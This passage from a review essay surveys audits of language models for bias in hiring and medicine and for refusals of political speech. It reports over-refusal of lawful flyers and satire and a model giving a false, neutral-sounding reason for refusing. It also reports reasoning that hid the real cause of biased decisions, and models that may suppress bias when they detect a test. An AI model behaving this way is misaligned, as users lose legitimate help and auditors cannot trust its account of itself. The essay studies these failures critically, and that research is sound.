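The differences between groups are harder to defend, because the same 760 files appear under all eight identities. Across identities, the systemic rejection rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% in the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training, when it averaged 20.1% for the older identities and 14.5% for the younger ones. The gap between the most and least favoured identities therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made the inequality worse, which is true if inequality is measured by the additional people rejected, but not if it is measured by the ratio.

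Because the profiles gave a job title but no dates of employment, a model may infer from a 1991 graduation year that a project engineer's career has stalled, as well as that the applicant is older. That inference would still penalise older applicants, but if models do make it, fuller CVs might shrink the gap.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo model at several stages of post-training, so researchers could track how its age penalty changed. The penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed afterwards. The same stage brought the biggest gain in attention to fit. If this holds for other models, developers can't simply skip the stage to avoid the penalty, because they would also lose that gain.

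The amount of systemic rejection depended on the test format, so the level of 17.3% is not a forecast for any labour market. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training again hurt older applicants, but the systemic rejection rates went from below 1% to between 47% and 55%.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on exam questions that both got wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would match a third of the time. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random errors.

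Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, as expected. Pairs of accurate models from different developers did too, which is less obvious. If this continues, competition between leading developers will protect applicants less as the models improve. However, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent models would give the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both are wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan's objection about questions of unequal difficulty also applies here.

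Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings where these were available. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation, because if a person misjudges a résumé, every model that rates it correctly will deviate in the same direction.

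They then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, around 20% got none. Using different models helped a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would have. However, some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

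A second simulation fixed the number of jobs, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. The results mostly supported Peng and Garg's theory of hiring with a shared algorithm. Applicants who found work got the firms they liked best when every firm used the same model. In that market, applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about twice as likely to get a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. However, firms did best with the newest model from each of five companies. Those models made similar errors but fewer of them, and the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

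### Dialect and word associations

A developer can train a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race, so some researchers test models with prompts that don't name a racial group. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues used dialect instead. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and instructing the models to be fair hid the bias only superficially.

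That comparison left open whether the models were reacting to race or to the low prestige of a non-standard dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that adds Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties. Because one Nigerian variety is standard and the other is not, the experiment can begin to separate the effect of prestige from that of race. The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten open models then judged the writer as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how strongly each model favoured words such as "reliable" or "shady". Across more than half a million scored observations, the models attached different stereotypes to different dialects.

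Word association tests are a step further from real decisions. Bai and colleagues adapted one in 2025 from a psychological test of people, and Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain how it works. The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to attach a name, say Ben or Julia, to each. The score is:

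share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A model that gives Ben three quarters of the career words and Julia three quarters of the family words scores 0.5, and an even split scores 0. Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 15 of 21 stereotypes, in models that showed little bias on tests that ask about groups directly. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) found the widest contrast in GPT-4's results for age, where the model showed the least bias of any category in direct questions and the most in associations. Bone and colleagues also found the most consistent penalty on age, so developers may have put less effort into reducing age bias than bias about race and sex.

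Some models remain accurate when a question implies a person's group without naming it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested this with questions that the text gave no basis for answering. Eight open models averaged 27% accuracy, a fall of 60 points, while the closed commercial models stayed close to perfect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that naming the dialect, which is spoken by urban youth in the Netherlands, and the ethnic group increased the bias. If models suppressed bias only when a group was mentioned explicitly, naming it should have reduced the bias. Psychologists still disagree about what the human version of the association test measures, and a high score is weak evidence that a model would discriminate in hiring.

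### Why hiring audits disagree

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White and male candidates. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no racial or gender gap.

Keita and colleagues found the opposite for pay. They gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asked them to estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary or a senior recruiter. All five estimated higher salaries for the male version in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's average difference was $899.

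Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training data and has since moved towards neutrality. This fits their results, but they had only one model from 2023. In the recent models that Bone and colleagues tested, the base versions already favoured women by 2.0 points, and post-training added 1.1. GPT-3.5 favoured men in the tests by Gao and by Keita, but in JobFair, an earlier audit that *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews, it was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. Since the direction of the same model's bias differed between tests, a model's generation can't fully explain it.

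Position effects are not the answer either. Gao and Keita both showed the model one candidate at a time, so nobody came first.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that gaps in interview rates grew from under 2% to as much as 12% when the researchers made prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and published description of its culture. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the company's remarks about diversity. So realistic prompts do not explain why other audits find a preference for men.

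The results depend partly on the exact cues and the question put to the model. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but also the wording, so that the woman might be an "understanding" people manager and the man a "technical" lead. Different pay estimates for those two jobs could be reasonable. In a follow-up on 300 résumés with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior one. Where that effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The follow-up therefore still shows some preference for men on pay, but it is smaller and less general than the headline result.

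Whether a test asks about candidates separately or side by side can matter even more. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing bias tests to ask both ways, for example whether a school should hire Mary, or whether it should hire Mary or James. They ran every pair in both orders. In one set of favourable scenarios, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap between men and women when it judged them separately, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to choose. On other tests, the models they tested gave stereotypical answers or attributed toxic remarks to men. These gaps largely closed when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question.

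When an employer asks a model to rank hundreds of similar applicants, the task is closer to a forced choice between applicants than to a separate question about each one. An audit supports a conclusion only about a particular model doing a particular task, so it makes little sense to call a model biased for or against women in general, and an employer who changes the task needs a new audit.

### Whether debiasing holds up

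The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. The instructions worked in a plain test. When the prompt included details about Meta as the employer, the gap for one model from the French company Mistral rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9%. These results are a reason for caution about GPT-5.4-mini's clean result, which came from a prompt that gave the employer's name and location but did not describe its culture.

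Having the models write out their reasoning removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning did not help to detect the problem. The researchers picked out 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its explanations never mentioned race or sex.

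Other tests give mixed evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias. Apsel and Jones found that it cut the average association score from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models and from 0.59 to 0.18 for Anthropic's, but made almost no difference for Google's or Meta's. In the side-by-side tests of Marcuzzi and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made the bias stronger. When models were allowed to decline to choose, the choices they did make were still skewed.

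Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal state. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the line from one average to the other as the direction that encodes race. Call that direction u (with a length of 1), the model's current state v, and the midpoint between the two groups b. The edit is:

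v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the state lies along the direction of race. After the edit this value is b for every candidate, so the groups no longer differ along that direction. Doing the same for sex brought the gaps below 2.5% in every scenario, and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. It lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

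This is the best result so far for debiasing under realistic conditions, though the tests still lacked detailed job descriptions. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have. It can also remove only biases that someone has thought to look for. The researchers covered only two races and two sexes, and did not edit for age.

### Advice about patients

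Medical audits apply the same method to patients instead of applicants. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) added the patient's sex and ethnicity to difficult multiple-choice questions about clinical cases and compared the accuracy of eight models across the versions. The differences were converted into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more even treatment. Claude 4 scored 0.81 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 0.76, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 and a small Llama model 0.18.

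The scores show that models can differ widely on the same cases, but not how many patients would get worse treatment, because doctors don't choose from a printed list of answers. A model can also score evenly across groups and still be too inaccurate to be useful. On a set of legal cases from the same project, the Llama models varied least between groups but scored only 12% to 25% on the task, compared with 46% to 60% for the closed models.

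A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing to answer. One Llama model declined more than 6,200 prompts in a mental-health test, often when the text described the person as a minor or a teenager. A clinic that used such a model to find urgent cases could miss young people in particular.

### Whether bias grows with size

Larger models tend to show more bias when a test is indirect or forces a choice. Marcuzzi and colleagues found this across 19 models in side-by-side tests. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Bai and colleagues found the same in word associations, where GPT-4 and the larger Claude and Llama models scored higher for bias than small ones. Spanish and Catalan tests of base models in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) gave similar results. That paper tentatively suggests that a model can't easily learn a language and the facts about a society without also learning the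 society's prejudices.

Other tests did not show the same link between model size and bias. In the Straattaal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both large and new, showed the strongest bias, but bias had no consistent relationship with size across the seven models. Mekky and colleagues found almost no difference in fairness between Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal, hiring and mental-health tasks. In the yes-or-no hiring test by Gao and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points, while a newer one with 70 billion showed no clear gap.

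Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because larger models are often newer and have had different post-training. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found that larger models were more biased about politicians, countries and companies, but that training models to follow instructions reduced the bias. Larger models plausibly learn more stereotypes and are also better at suppressing them when they detect a fairness test. The finding by Kim and colleagues that larger, more accurate models share more errors may matter more for harm at scale than any trend in bias.

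### What averages hide

A model's average harm score may come mostly from a few very bad answers. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The researchers combined the four scores into one measure of harm that rises steeply when several are high. They then compared its average over all prompts with its average over the worst 5%.

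Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, had an overall average harm score of 0.16 and an average of 1.69 on its worst 5% of prompts. That 5%, about 45 prompts, produced more than half of its total harm score. Llama 3.1 405B, the worst model, averaged 2.15 overall and 8.40 on its worst 5%, so its harm was much less concentrated. A hospital or school that reads only the overall averages would learn little about how bad the worst answers are.

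In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, ranking the 11 models by their worst answers gives almost the same order as ranking them by their average, with only second and third place swapped. This gives little support to their further claim that averages mislead when one is choosing between models. Two of the judges were also among the models tested, and Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own developer, because judge and model share errors.

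Averaging over different uses raises a similar problem. Mekky and colleagues give medicine, law, hiring and mental health three times the weight of chatbots and news summaries, and report that GPT-4.1 drops sharply in the ranking as a result. But their published unweighted totals do not match their component scores, and a plain average of those scores puts GPT-4.1 fifth of eight, the same place it has with the weights. The component scores are more informative than a single total, because GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for recommending films but 0.10 on a mental-health task.

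When hiring audits measure the average racial gap, errors against Black applicants and errors against White applicants cancel out. Each of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, including the four with no clear racial gap, gave different verdicts on at least 547 of the 24,024 pairs, and one did so on 3,643, or 15%. The random element was switched off, so the name probably caused most of these differences. Applicants who lose interviews because of their names are harmed even if Black and White applicants lose them equally often.

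## Tests of models for restrictions on speech

In a refusal audit, the tester changes the government or opinion that a request concerns and checks whether the model still helps. The method is similar to a counterfactual audit for discrimination, in which the tester changes the name on a CV. Refusal audits can show what a model declines to write, but not how much speech the refusals prevent, because a user may turn to another model or write the text herself.

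### How a refusal audit works

One request might ask for a protest flyer against the king of the United Kingdom, and the matching request might ask for the same flyer against the king of Thailand. The tester sends each request several times and labels each answer as help or refusal.

Refusal rates from different audits are hard to compare because the audits count different answers as refusals. A statement such as "I can't help with that" is easy to classify, but a poem about a president that contains no criticism is harder when the request was for satire. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) counts such a poem as a refusal, along with answers that set out both sides when the model was asked for a yes or no. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, counted answers that contradicted the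 request as refusals, but not answers that fulfilled it and added counterarguments.

The tester must also decide which requests a model ought to fulfil, since a model that declines to write a death threat does not restrict lawful speech. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues left out illegal content and chose subjects of live public debate, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in China. But the law varies by country, so a flyer insulting Thailand's king is legal in Australia and a crime in Thailand. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which protects political criticism whatever the local law says, so a developer that applied every country's speech laws would fail the audit by that standard.

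### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board is a group of experts that makes binding decisions about what content Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow. In March 2026 the Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results in July. It chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each country it named four targets, such as a leader or the government in general.

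Each model received seven requests about each target, and each request was repeated five times. Two requests asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material about violence against the authorities. This produced 13,524 usable answers. People labelled a sample to tune automatic classifiers, which then matched human labels on 97% of a fresh sample. All requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia. The tests used the underlying models that other companies build on, with the cloud providers' extra content filters switched off, so the results may not match what users of the chatbot apps see.

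On average the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive countries and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The models varied widely:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
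| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of the requests about permissive countries and 66% of those about restrictive ones. Much of the 14% therefore comes from two models that often refused to criticise governments of either kind.

Two models refused nothing, so the limits on criticism in March 2026 varied by model. Someone free to choose a chatbot could have had every flyer written. A pupil whose school has bought software built on Claude Sonnet 4 does not have that choice, and may not know which model the software uses.

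The models' stated reasons for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping. In at least one refusal, the stated reason was that it could not criticise "any other political leader" either. Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the model applied a neutral rule.

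Speech law does not explain the whole pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey enforces its laws against insulting him. Taiwan protects free speech, but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, mainly because of Anthropic's models. The audit has too few countries, all hand-picked, to separate the effect of a law from other differences, such as how much English text criticises each leader.

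The models refused 41% of the opinion questions about both groups of countries, and over 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but less likely to see good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. A few models that often gave opinions account for most of these differences. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, advised against both supporting restrictive governments and protesting against them. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of the answers that discouraged protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Concern about risk therefore seems to explain these answers better than loyalty to the governments does, although both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

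Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and one of the ten models, Llama 4 Maverick, was Meta's. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research, and the result for Meta's model was unfavorable. The larger weakness is that the main comparison is based on two prompts. The Board says that it cannot determine what caused the gap and that the results may not hold for later versions of the models.

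### Whether refusal has become rare

The Future of Free Speech tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in February 2024, and eight models, including newer ones from these companies, in August and September 2025. Between the two tests, the share of controversial but lawful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. Among the other models tested in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 fulfilled every request, the Meta and Mistral models each fulfilled 95%, DeepSeek's model fulfilled 80% and Alibaba's Qwen3 fulfilled 53%.

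*That Violates My Policies*, a summary by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, concludes that outright refusal has "declined and become rare". The decline is clear, though the 2025 test used more prompts, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. But "rare" is too strong for the 2025 test, in which the eight models refused about one request in six on average and Qwen3 refused nearly half.

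Whether models refused depended heavily on the kind of help requested. In the 2025 test, the six models from outside China always wrote the arguments for a position when asked. But Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of requests for a Facebook post taking the position, and GPT-5 refused 32%. In the Oversight Board's test, too, most models refused to write flyers more often than poems. Users can therefore learn what one side of a debate thinks more easily than they can get help taking part in it.

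An average over many topics can also hide a high refusal rate on one of them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues quote Meta's report that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics. The Oversight Board reports a 30% refusal rate for a version of the same model on criticism of restrictive governments. The two figures are compatible because Meta's covers a much broader range of topics.

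### Criticism and calls to action

Political scientists have found that the Chinese state tolerates a lot of criticism online but removes posts that could bring people together to act. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models make the same distinction. They wrote 216 lawful, non-violent requests. Each request either expressed an opinion or asked for help organising others, either supported or opposed the government, and concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between places.

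Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of requests about China. They refused 24% of the same requests when these were about a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they were about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

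The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help organising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even for supporters of the government, refusals rose from 24% for opinions to 54% for organising. Organising something non-political raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so organising alone doesn't explain the larger increases.

However, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, even though most of them could tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the plain criticism as non-mobilising, and the fourth sometimes refused even to classify. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer who faces penalties for allowing too much has little reason to permit criticism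 that a government might find useful.

American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none about the other places. They refused 15% of requests for help organising but only 0.5% of requests for opinions. Whether the user supported the government affected their refusals more than it affected those of the Chinese models. Asking for help organising raised their refusal rate by about 7 percentage points when the user supported the government and 22 points when the user opposed it.

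This distinction may explain why two results seem to conflict. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that the leading Western models treated sensitive questions about China no differently from matched questions about Western history. Amazon's Nova was the only clear exception among Western models. Yet several Western models in the Oversight Board's test often refused to write flyers against restrictive governments. Frank mostly asked models to answer questions, whereas the Board asked for material that people could use at a protest.

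### Why comparisons by country of developer are fragile

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, while the other models refused at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the refusals stem from the topics and not just from a general lack of ability.

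It is harder to show that Chinese models refuse political requests in general more often than American ones do. Some models refuse more requests of every kind, so Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests, such as requests for help rigging an election, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

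A comparison of this kind has only eight models, so adding prompts does not help much. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home country influences the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these effects. The experiment that changes only the place named in a request is more reliable, because it compares each model with itself.

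### What refusal counts miss

A model can also restrict speech by slanting its answers. To measure this, Frank wrote 32 sensitive prompts about China and matched each with a prompt about a Western case. One pair covered the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts).

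When asked 16 of the China prompts in Chinese, Alibaba's 2024 Qwen model refused 6% of the time, a 2025 model refused 25% of the time, and two models from February 2026 never refused. The average steering score rose over the same period from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5, while scores on the Western cases stayed close to 1. An auditor who counted only refusals would have rated the 2026 models the most open of the four.

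The figures are rough, since 25% is only four prompts out of 16 and the models differ in size. Two answers that counted as compliance were short official scripts, which the judge rated as close to refusals. AI judges also reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. But human reviewers confirmed the main finding for an older Qwen model, coding 94% of its Chinese-language answers as propaganda. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate 88% of the time on the same questions, so not all Chinese models show this steering.

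Other audits found restrictions that counting refusals would miss. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so an English-language audit would overstate how helpful these models are to Chinese speakers. Pan and Xu found that a Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

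Researchers could look for restrictions inside the model. Frank found and removed the direction in each model's internal state that separates politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, much as Karvonen and Marks removed the directions for race and sex. Refusals stopped in all four models he edited. In three, the answers remained mostly factual, although accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The fourth, a Qwen model, began confusing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. This suggests that post-training adds a restriction to some models while leaving their knowledge intact, and that in others the restriction and the knowledge are hard to separate.

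Small audits can be badly wrong about individual models. When Frank screened models with eight prompts each, Moonshot's Kimi K2 refused sensitive questions about China 88 percentage points more often than the matched Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's Ernie rose from −50 to +74 points.

### How limits enter a model

#### Training text from controlled media

Governments that control what people publish on the web also influence what models learn from it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used training collection matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%.

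The researchers gave Llama 2 additional training on such text to test its effect. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were, nearly 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than those of the original model. Human raters also judged commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour a government more in its own language where the press was less free, although this is a correlation. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

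State-controlled outlets seem to supply a growing share of the state-backed news in training text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined state-backed outlets ranging from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to controlled ones such as Russia's RT. In a major web collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages from state-backed outlets in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The figures are based on a 2025 classification of outlets applied to every year, but a 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

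The increase came mainly from a fall in independent outlets, which dropped from 0.22% to about 0.01% of English pages. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and all state-backed outlets together fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The recent part of the change came mostly from independent publishers blocking the crawlers that collect text for AI training. When a broadcaster blocks them to protect its journalism, propaganda makes up a larger share of the text that remains. The problem is greater in languages with little text online. State-backed outlets supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in the collection, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

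#### Government rules and pressure

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content such as incitement to subvert the state. Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a public chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China added detailed requirements in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, a developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. Assessors test the model on 300 of them, and it must refuse at least 95%.

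The standard also requires developers to filter illegal content out of training text at several stages, as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, guidance from 2024 covered not only refusals but also how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. A developer who follows such guidance would steer the model's answers on these subjects.

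CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely. Enforcement has continued, however, and in September 2026 Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* reported that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other services had tightened their review of training and output content, in a campaign aimed mainly at fake news, impersonation and harm to minors. A general AI law is still under consideration, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared.

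Some evidence suggests that these rules cause refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model Pan and Xu tested that predates August 2023, refused 10% of their questions, while the later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. But ChatGLM also originated at a university, which may explain why it refused less often.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to exclude. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else, so it is far weaker than China's licensing system. It could still affect other users, because changing one model for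 everyone may be cheaper for a company than maintaining a separate version for the government.

American officials have less freedom to pressure companies outside government contracts. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the officials' behalf. The ruling does not help much when the pressure is informal and the company never mentions it.

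It is unclear whether the order has changed any model. Chatbots fulfilled more controversial requests in September 2025 than in February 2024, but Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that some models had already become more open by April 2025, before the president signed the order.

#### Company policy

Developers also set limits of their own, and most describe them vaguely. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the published rules of eight companies, only Mistral specified which groups its hate speech rule protects. DeepSeek bans content that is "offensive" or "vulgar" without defining either word. None of the seven companies with rules on disinformation fully explained what harm those rules are meant to prevent. (xAI had no specific rule on hate speech or disinformation.)

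Company policy probably explains much of the difference in how readily models give political opinions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed, and Claude Opus 4 mostly declined to take sides about any country, while Grok 4 Fast nearly always answered. But Google's two models behaved differently when asked for flyers, so a company's intentions don't fully determine what its models do. Many developers tell users not to break local laws. A model trained with that rule in mind might treat Thailand's law against insulting the king as a reason to refuse a request from an Australian, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

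Some companies are trying to make their models refuse less often. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method intended to replace many flat refusals with partial or limited answers. This will often help users, but auditors will find it harder to see what the model has left out.

### AI moderation of users' posts

Social media companies increasingly use large models to moderate what people post, so these models affect even people who have never used a chatbot. A model scores each post against the platform's rules, and the platform may then remove the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer.

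Even an accurate moderation model will remove a lot of lawful speech when most posts are lawful. Suppose people publish 100 million posts a day and 1% of them break the rules. If the model catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest, it removes 900,000 posts correctly and 990,000 wrongly each day. A higher threshold for removal would reduce the wrongful removals but leave more abuse online.

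The errors also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the computer scientist Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in the data already contained the bias. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's handling of posts about Israel and Palestine during the violence of May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones and more often left harmful posts online when they were in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

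Those findings concern older, simpler systems. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that language models detect toxic posts better than traditional classifiers. The models still sometimes mistake quoting abuse for committing it, and so flag people who are arguing against it. If several platforms used the same model for moderation, a person whose writing was misjudged by it would lose posts on all of them, much like an applicant rejected by every employer that uses the same screening tool.

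AI moderation may also protect free speech, because people who receive threats whenever they post may stop posting. In the example above, 900,000 more abusive posts would stay online every day without the model. Human moderators could not read 100 million posts a day, and those who read the worst of them often suffer as a result. Tests of models can measure wrongful removals but not how many people speak because they feel safer, so it is a mistake to treat the number of removals as a measure of lost speech. Wrongful removals are easier to accept if users learn why a post was removed and can appeal to a person.

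### Censorship, editorial choice or safety

Researchers disagree about what to call a developer's refusal, partly because they define censorship differently. Pan and Xu define it as restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. Yadav and colleagues use the word for any explicit refusal that stems from a request's political sensitivity, whether or not a state demanded it. The Oversight Board writes of "censorship-by-proxy", which can occur without anyone intending it. Claude's refusal to write a flyer against the Thai king is not censorship under the first definition unless Thailand pressed Anthropic for it, but it could be under the other two.

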